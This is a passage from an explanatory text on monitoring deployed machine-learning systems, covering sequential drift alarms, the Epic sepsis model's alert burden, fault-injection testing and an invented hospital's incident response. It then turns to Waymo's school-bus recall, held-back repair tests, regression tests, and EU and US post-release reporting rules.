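| 20% | 32 | 8 hours | 490 |

Small faults can do more harm than large ones before the alarm goes off, because they take much longer to detect. Slow labels increase the harm further. If each label took 30 days to arrive, the model would make another 9,000 extra errors in the case shown in the first row.

The value of λ determines which faults the test finds quickly. With λ = 1, the test is best at detecting a rise to about 10%, but if the new rate is below about 7.1%, the total tends to shrink and the alarm may never go off. With λ = 0.63, the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.97, and the test needs about 370 labels to detect an 8% rate and 165 to detect a 10% rate.

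A long period of good performance also delays the alarm. After 200 labels at a 5% error rate, the total has typically fallen to about 0.05, and if the model then gets worse, the total first has to climb back to 1. One solution, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe for sequential tests in general, is to start a new test at every label and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. For the running total, this means resetting it to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

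Restarting weakens the guarantee. A limit of 20 then guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 labels apart on average, which is useless. A limit of 3,000 guarantees an average gap of at least 3,000 labels, or a month at 100 labels a day, but detecting an 8% error rate then takes roughly 850 labels.

The order in which labels arrive also matters. If doctors report the model's mistakes sooner than its correct answers, the early labels will contain too many errors, and the total could reach the limit even though the model hasn't changed. Random review avoids this if the hospital enters each day's results together.

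### Ignoring harmless changes

The running total treats 5% as the known error rate before release, but the hospital only estimated that rate from a test. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this uncertainty. Their alarm goes off when

lowest plausible live error rate > highest plausible error rate before release + tolerated increase

In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled test cases left the original error rate uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points, and they tolerated an increase of 5 points. They update the lower limit on the live error rate as labels arrive, and it stays valid each time they check it. The method also works if labels arrive late and in batches.

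One test of the alarm used a model that reads handwritten digits, with images that had been blurred, shifted or overlaid with a zigzag. Only shifting the digits consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm, although a person would arguably find it the mildest of the three changes.

When the data keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 labels with 5% errors, and the error rate then rises to 8%. The overall average won't pass 6% until after another 5,000 labels. A monitor that restarts each month would react sooner.

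*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses a running total, but it bets on how strange each new case looks. It scores every labelled case, for instance by how far the prediction was from the truth, and ranks the score among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so betting on the ranks makes no profit on average. If new cases keep ranking as unusually strange, the total grows. An alarm set to go off when the total reaches c has at most a 1 in c chance of ever going off falsely.

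Earlier tests of this type also raise alarms for harmless changes. WATCH is designed to adapt to mild changes by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. It also keeps a second total based only on the inputs, which helps explain an alarm. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data that can be read as sepsis risk by age. WATCH adapted without raising an alarm when patients became somewhat younger, but it raised one when they became much older than those in the training data. It also raised one when the relation between age and risk changed, as it might if a new infection were especially severe in children. In this last case, the second total stayed low, which pointed to concept shift.

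The first versions of the paper left a necessary assumption out of the theory. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and say it doesn't affect their experiments.

### Alarm overload and the Epic sepsis model

Statistically valid alarms can overwhelm the people who receive them. Leest and colleagues trace alert fatigue to thresholds that engineers set without knowing enough about what is normal. An engineer might decide that a 10% change in the share of premium customers should trigger an alarm, and record the reason only in a chat message. Someone investigating the alarm a year later may not know why the limit is 10%.

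Some of the clearest evidence of overload comes from a model that issues alarms. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. The paper adds that the pandemic may have made the model less accurate, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

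An outside study published in 2021 showed that the model also missed most cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarises the results: standard alert thresholds caught 33% of admitted patients with sepsis, and only 12% of alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each real one. Changing the threshold could not have fixed both problems.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set each version's threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

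| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most of its alarms were still false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its AUROC was highest, it flagged about 14 patients a day by these figures. About three of them developed sepsis, as did another two whom the model missed. The hospitals also needed very different thresholds, from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a threshold copied from another hospital could miss far more than 40% of cases.

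Even the 60% figure is too high, because Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught from 60% to about 42%.

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but only 0.62 when each score counted separately. There were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing further alerts for a while after the first, and simulated doing so for eight hours. A patient who stayed above the threshold for that long would then cause one alert instead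 of about 32. The same rule would help with a monitor that keeps reporting one broken scanner, as long as it doesn't silence alarms about other scanners.

The labels in these studies also have weaknesses. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ damage and doctors had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert that prompted doctors to take these steps could therefore help create the label that made it look correct. An alert that led to early treatment could instead prevent the organ damage and so look like a false alarm. The second version was raising live alerts during the study, so both effects could have changed its results.

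The model's scores might also have only reflected what doctors already suspected. To check, Wong and colleagues excluded any score that came after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The second version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so its scores did not simply reflect doctors' suspicions.

According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the new version on its own patients, a step many hospitals skip when they adopt such tools.

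### Testing the monitor with known faults

If a monitor has raised no alarm for a year, either nothing went wrong or the monitor doesn't work. Staff can test it by deliberately creating a fault and measuring how long the alarm takes to go off.

The hospital could do this on a copy of its live images, so that no patient is affected:

1. Choose a fault and its size, such as inverted greyscale on 5% of images.
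2. Start it at a random time in an ordinary week's data.
3. Record when the monitor raises an alarm, and how many wrong scores the model produced before then.
4. Repeat this with other weeks, and run the monitor on the same weeks without the fault to count false alarms.

The detection delay should include the wait for labels. A test that gives the monitor every diagnosis immediately might show a delay of five days when the real delay would be 35. The test should also include gradual faults, because a monitor that compares each week with the previous one may never detect a slow decline.

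*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reports two experiments of this kind, comparing a sequential test that uses only true labels with one that also uses labels from another model, with the correction described earlier. Each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled cases.

| Injected fault | Error limit passed | Alarm with added labels | Alarm with true labels only |
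|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually noisier photographs | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Harder questions for a language model, from step 200 | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The added labels reduced the delay between crossing the limit and raising an alarm from 200 steps to 160 in the first experiment and from 250 to 220 in the second, a useful but modest gain. A third method, which used no true labels, raised no alarm about the photographs before the experiment ended. In the second experiment, even the better method took about 300 steps from the start of the fault to raise an alarm, including the 80 steps before the average error rate since the beginning crossed the limit.

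Better labelling models shortened the delay further. The alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest of the five models and at about step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. When the researchers ran the language-model monitor with no fault present, the false alarm rate stayed below their 15% limit. The main comparisons used a limit of 25%, which is high for a hospital. A stricter limit would have made every delay longer.

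Injected faults can only include problems that someone has thought of, and adding noise to a photograph is much simpler than reproducing a new disease. Naveed and colleagues recommend a wider range, including corrupted data, server failures, tool misuse by an agent, and several faults at once. Testing several faults at once is important because one fault can hide another. If a broken server stops sending portable-scanner images, which have the most errors, the overall error rate may fall even as the model gets worse on the rest.

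### How much evidence there is for monitoring tools

Few published monitors have passed any such test. In their November 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported an evaluation in live production. Most of the 45 were commercial or other non-academic sources, especially tool websites. One vendor, Superwise, reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, which is evidence that people use the product but not that its alarms are correct.

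Of the 50 sources that covered generative AI, 33 were tool websites. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept shift, which input monitors can't detect.

A lack of evaluations doesn't show that the tools fail. In a live evaluation, staff can investigate each alarm and count the false ones, but they don't know how many faults the monitor missed. Naveed and colleagues therefore suggest also checking a sample of cases that raised no alarm. Injecting faults also helps reveal misses, because the tester knows exactly when each fault began.

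Rao and colleagues reached similar conclusions from three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and from a review of 87 papers. They report what participants and authors consider difficult, but do not measure how often each problem occurs. The problems they list include a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, a lack of ways to set baselines and alarm thresholds, a shortage of reliable labels, the cost of following a system over a long period, and logs scattered across different computers.

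A common standard could specify how to report detection delay and false alarms, but it couldn't set one alarm threshold for both a sepsis model and a shopping site. The four health systems in the Epic study needed different thresholds even for the same model. One workshop participant asked whether outside monitoring tools were available and whether anyone had assessed them. More than half of the approaches and tools that Naveed and colleagues reviewed had no published assessment.

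## From alarm to repair

When a monitor raises an alarm, the hospital has to protect patients before it knows what is wrong. The alarm may be false, one program may have a fault, or the model may have been missing patients for weeks. The steps in the table therefore often overlap. Most of them depend on records and decisions that have to exist before the alarm, so they belong in the original test plan.

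| Step | Question to settle | What the plan must already provide |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Did the system fail, or only the monitor? | Stored inputs and outputs, and a copy of every version in use |
| Judge severity | How many people does it affect, and what is the worst outcome? | The hazard list, and a count of all cases as well as failures |
| Limit the harm | Which part of the system should stop? | An old version ready to run, staff who can take over, a named person who decides |
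| Find the cause | Which component, change or instruction led to the failure? | Logs from every stage and a dated list of changes |
| Repair | Who can change the faulty part? | A named owner for each component, including those from suppliers |
| Test the repair | Does it work on cases the engineers haven't seen? | Oracles, pass criteria and someone to hold cases back |
| Add regression tests | Could a later change bring the failure back? | Tests that run automatically before each release |
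| Revise the hazard list | What else could fail in a similar way? | The reason for each entry on the list |

Suppose a radiologist at the invented hospital notices a score on a six-year-old's X-ray, which the plan does not allow. A technician runs the stored image through the version that was live that day and gets the same score, which confirms the failure. If the rerun had not produced the score, the alarm could still have been real, because some faults are intermittent, as one of Anthropic's server faults was. The child's file has January 1, 1980 as the date of birth, because the registration software fills in that date when the real one is missing. Staff search the last 30 days of images for the same date of birth and find 60, 24 of them of children.

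The hospital could switch the model off, but that would protect fewer than one child a day while about 190 sick adults a day lost their place at the front of the queue. Restoring the previous version of the model wouldn't help, because the fault is in the registration software. Withholding the score from any image with that date of birth is a better option, and it affects two images a day. If staff didn't yet know about the date, a wider limit would make sense for a few hours, such as sending every image from the child's clinic straight to a radiologist. Either way, they should copy the logs and the running software before changing anything, or they may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

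The repair looks simple. The registration software should leave missing dates blank, so that the existing rule sends those images to a person. But the model's developers don't own that software, and unless someone is assigned the repair, the temporary limit could stay in place for months.

### Who noticed the school-bus failures

The best-documented recent example of these steps concerns Waymo's self-driving cars and school buses. Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus.

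A Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus on September 22, and media coverage of the incident led the road-safety regulator NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

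Most of the other public cases came from cameras on school buses. The Austin school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19 and November 14, 2025 (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). Atlanta's schools had reported six violations since May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

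These cameras served as a monitor that Waymo had not built, and they recorded only what happened near the buses that carried them. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses. That could mean that the cars behaved better in Los Angeles, or that there were fewer cameras to record violations.

Waymo's own field monitoring also detected the problem, including the first known event. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, dates that event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on too early. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why cars were passing buses more often and identified a cause.

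### The first repair

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had caused no known trouble around school buses until Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The new version, dated August 20, reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In this version, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

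Neither part was clearly broken by itself, so testing each one separately could have missed the problem. A test of the whole system would have needed both a loading bus and whatever led the car to infer that it was in the way.

On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule. The new software prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo validated the change and installed it in stages between November 5 and 17. On December 2, the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall required no further work on the cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

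To limit harm immediately, the Austin district also demanded in a November 20 memo that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the cars obeyed the law. That would have narrowed the operating domain by time of day, removing about eight hours of daily service. Four days later, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo had paused or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo kept driving during those hours.

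Waymo defends continuing to operate by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its safety chief, quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), said that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. That is a low standard, since Austin's cameras catch human drivers illegally passing the buses about 7,000 times a year. If Waymo paused service and riders switched to ordinary taxis, children might be no safer.

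But the comparison requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which Waymo had not published. A software fault also differs from one driver's carelessness because every car with the same software may repeat it. Waymo took the more cautious course with the construction-zone fault described earlier and restricted freeway driving.

### Violations after the repair

The district also wrote in its memo that five violations had occurred after November 5, when Waymo reported that the updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. All 19 violations known at the time took place by November 14, three days before the last cars received the update. A record of which version each car was running is needed to settle the question.

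Later incidents are harder to explain away. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes the district's police chief on a video from December 1. Students were boarding a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when a Waymo car passed it.

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo collected data there with two cars for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying* describes one on December 19, when a car slowed but did not appear to stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By then the cameras had recorded 22 violations, and children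 were visible in seven of them. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update.

By mid-January the total was 24. Austin had recorded 19 violations in the roughly 12 weeks before the repair was complete and five in the two months after it. Excluding holidays, the rate was about 1.5 per school week before the repair and one per week after. If the rate had stayed at 1.5, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of seeing five or fewer violations after the repair. The problem continued after the repair, and these counts can't establish whether it was reduced.

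### What NHTSA asked for

Counting how often the cars met a stopped bus would help. That number was one of many things that the regulator requested from Waymo on December 3, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The letter is a useful checklist for anyone deciding what a system should log. For each incident, it asked for:

- the date, time and coordinates, and the exact version of the software and hardware;
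- whether the car was inside its operational design domain and whether any part of the system was working in a degraded state;
- when the car asked for remote help, with video of that help;
- video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it;
- the paths that the car had planned and the movements that it had predicted for other road users;
- how Waymo learned of the incident, whether it took the car out of service, and what it did before putting the car back.

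Waymo also had to list every related design change since March 2020, with the reason for the change and the versions before and after it, and any changes likely in the next 120 days. A company can't reconstruct most of this later. The predictions, for instance, are essential for understanding the August fault, because the video would show only a car that stopped and then drove on.

For the X-ray system, a similar log would hold the image before and after conversion, the version of each program, the score, the reported age, the position on the worklist, and the time a radiologist opened the image. It should also record when someone overrides a warning.

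### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the January incidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up students. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The day was clear and dry.

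The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the driver behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

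Even if the November repair worked perfectly, it might not have prevented this, because the car did not decide by itself that it was blocking the bus. It stopped, was apparently unsure about the signals, and acted on a wrong answer from the assistant. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the reason for the wrong answer matters. The assistant may have had a poor picture, too little time or a misleading screen, or may simply have made a mistake.

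Testers can treat the assistant as a component by sending recorded scenes with known answers through the normal software, mixed in with ordinary requests, and counting the wrong replies. The scenes should include glare, delayed video and stop arms partly hidden by another vehicle. Suppose, as an invented example, that cars send this question to assistants 1,000 times a week while the signals are active, and assistants are wrong 1% of the time. About ten cars a week would then pass a loading bus. Asking a second assistant before any car moves would reduce this to one every ten weeks if the two made mistakes independently, but they may both be looking at the same bad picture. The car could also keep waiting whenever its own sensors detect an extended arm, whatever the assistant answers, since an unnecessary wait usually lasts only a minute or two and wrongly passing the bus could kill a child.

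### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, replacing the October 2025 investigation. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency will assess whether the software remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing's statement that "a majority" of the incidents identified in the earlier investigation happened after November 17, 2025.

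NHTSA keeps the total confidential, but the public cases give some idea of it. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 violations by mid-November 2025. If the agency counted all of them, at least 26 more must have followed the remedy, because most of the incidents came after it. Austin had reported only five of those later violations by mid-January. But the period after the remedy was much longer than the two months in which most of the fleet ran the faulty version, so the rate per encounter could have fallen even though most of the incidents came later.

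The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". March to November includes about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays, and a gap that long would be extremely unlikely at Austin's earlier rate of one violation a week. If the cameras and Waymo's routes stayed the same, something improved. But the improvement may have come from changes made after the recall, whereas the query concerns the remedy of November 2025. A car can also pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation.

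A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. The query was still open in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. By then Waymo had again stopped using freeways, after California barred its cars from them because of further construction-zone incidents.

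### One symptom, several causes

Every incident looked the same from the roadside, with a Waymo car passing a school bus it should have waited for, but the incidents did not all have the same cause.

| Incident | What the car did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered by the recall | Stopped or slowed, then drove on | The software judged that the car was blocking a priority vehicle |
| Austin, December 19 | Slowed but did not appear to stop | Not public |
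| Austin, January 12 | Stopped, asked for help, then drove on | A person gave the wrong answer; why is not yet known |

Hints of other causes appeared before the recall. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. Some of the other seven may not have led to citations in time to be counted, but some may have had a different cause. If any of Atlanta's six cases dates from May, the August 20 software can't have caused it. Before announcing a repair, engineers should try to assign every known incident to a cause and publish how many remain unexplained.

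The invented hospital could make the same mistake with its registration software. Staff found the 24 children by searching for January 1, 1980, so all 24 had the same cause. Suppose they now check every image scored that month with a program that recognises children's bones, and find nine more children. In five of these cases a clerk had entered a parent's date of birth, and in the other four a technician had overridden the warning about a missing date. Leaving missing dates blank would fix the first 24 cases but none of these nine.

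Tests copied from the reported cases would not reveal this. Twenty-four files with the date January 1, 1980 would all pass after the repair, and adding more files with that date would not help. Better tests start from the hazard that a child's image gets a score and vary everything that could lead to it, including the people.

The tests Waymo used to validate its hotfix are not public, so outsiders cannot know whether they were too narrow. The day in the parking lot varied the make of bus, and Waymo said it had collected data on different light patterns and conditions, which should help the software recognise buses. But a four-hour session with two cars in a parking lot could hardly reproduce a busy road at 7:55 in the morning, with human drivers passing the bus and an assistant answering from another state.

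A repair can also cause the opposite failure. A car that never moves near a school bus would pass every test based on the violations, but it would block the road behind a bus parked for the night. The tests therefore also need to include a bus with its lights off, a bus that has just pulled in its stop arm, and an ambulance approaching from behind while children are still crossing.

### Testing on cases held back from the engineers

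Engineers who have seen every failure can make a repair that fixes those failures and little else, often without meaning to. To guard against this, someone outside the repair team can set aside some of the failures before the engineers see them.

At the hospital, a quality manager could keep 11 of the 33 children's images, chosen at random, and give the engineers the other 22. When the engineers say the repair is ready, the manager sends the 11 through the whole system, starting at registration. A repair that covers only missing dates has a 1.3% chance of passing, because all 11 would have to be cases with missing dates. The split must keep related cases together, such as three X-rays of one child, since the engineers would otherwise have already seen a case used in the test.

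Passing is weaker evidence than failing. At 95% confidence, 11 passes out of 11 rule out only a remaining failure rate above 24%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The held-back cases also come from the same month and the same clinics as the others. Holding back a whole clinic would test whether the repair works in a new place, just as a carmaker could repair a fault using videos from Austin and then test the repair on videos from Atlanta.

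The held-back cases can fairly test only one repair attempt. If the repair fails, the engineers will need to see why, and those cases then join the ones they work from. Keeping the cases secret and reporting only "pass" or "fail" makes them usable for longer, but after enough attempts the engineers will find a version that passes by luck. The next attempt therefore needs some new cases.

A serious objection to holding cases back when lives are at risk is that the missing cases might contain the clue that explains the fault. A school district would find it hard to defend keeping videos of near misses from the company that could prevent the next one. A reasonable compromise is to give the engineers everything and have other testers write new cases from the hazard description, without looking at the repair. Those testers can vary the street, the bus and the traffic, and the engineers see the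 results only at the end. New incidents in the field can then serve as a final held-back set, though people may be hurt in them.

The repair should also go through the staged release described earlier, with the old and new versions compared per encounter rather than per week. Suppose a faulty version passes one in 500 stopped buses. Showing with 95% confidence that the repaired version does better takes about 1,500 encounters without a violation. A fleet that meets 100 stopped buses a day would need 15 school days, so a week without a violation is too little evidence that the repair worked.

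### Regression tests and the hazard list

Once the repair works, the cases that exposed the fault become regression tests, which run before every later release. Each test needs the stored input, the expected behaviour and a note on the original incident, so that nobody later deletes it as pointless. It must also start early enough to include the step that caused the fault. If the hospital's test begins with a finished image file that has a blank date of birth, it will pass even after an update makes the registration software fill in dates again.

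Such tests have to cover more than the part that changed. In Waymo's August release, engineers had altered how the software predicts what other road users will do, and the failure appeared in how the car waited for buses. A permanent test that the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm might have caught this, but only if the simulated traffic also caused the software to register the car as being in the way.

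Variable outputs complicate the pass rule. If a language model has 300 regression tests, and each has a 1% chance of failing by luck, 95% of harmless releases will fail at least one. A better rule is to run each test many times and limit its failure rate, with no failures allowed for the most dangerous behaviour. Developers also need to keep the tests out of the training data, or the model may learn the answers to those cases without getting better at similar ones.

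Regression tests cover past failures, and the hazard list should help the team find the next one. After January 12, a list for self-driving cars needs an entry for a wrong answer from a remote assistant, and the team should check what other questions cars send to assistants. After the August fault, the team should also look for other situations in which a car must stay still even though it is in someone's way, such as at a railway crossing or when a police officer raises a hand. The hospital should similarly look for other fields that its software fills in when the true value is missing, such as the patient's sex or the type of scanner.

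### What the law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 72 requires a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the most widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. For medical devices, providers report most incidents under the existing medical-device rules instead.

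Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They depend on the high-risk rules, which EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, a vehicle manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and remedy the defect free of charge. An over-the-air software update counts as a remedy, but the manufacturer must still report the defect, even if every car already has the update. The report makes the defect public and lets the regulator check the remedy against the reported problem. NHTSA can also compel answers. Its letter to Waymo mentions penalties for failing to respond of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

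A model in a medical device may need frequent repairs, but each significant change may need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, a manufacturer that follows it can make those changes without a new application.

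The manufacturer of the X-ray model could, for example, get advance approval to retrain it for new scanners, provided the miss rate on held-back images from each scanner stays below 5%. Extending the model to children would probably need a new review, because it would change the patients the model is meant for. An urgent repair may fall outside the plan as well, since the manufacturer had to describe its changes before it knew what would go wrong.
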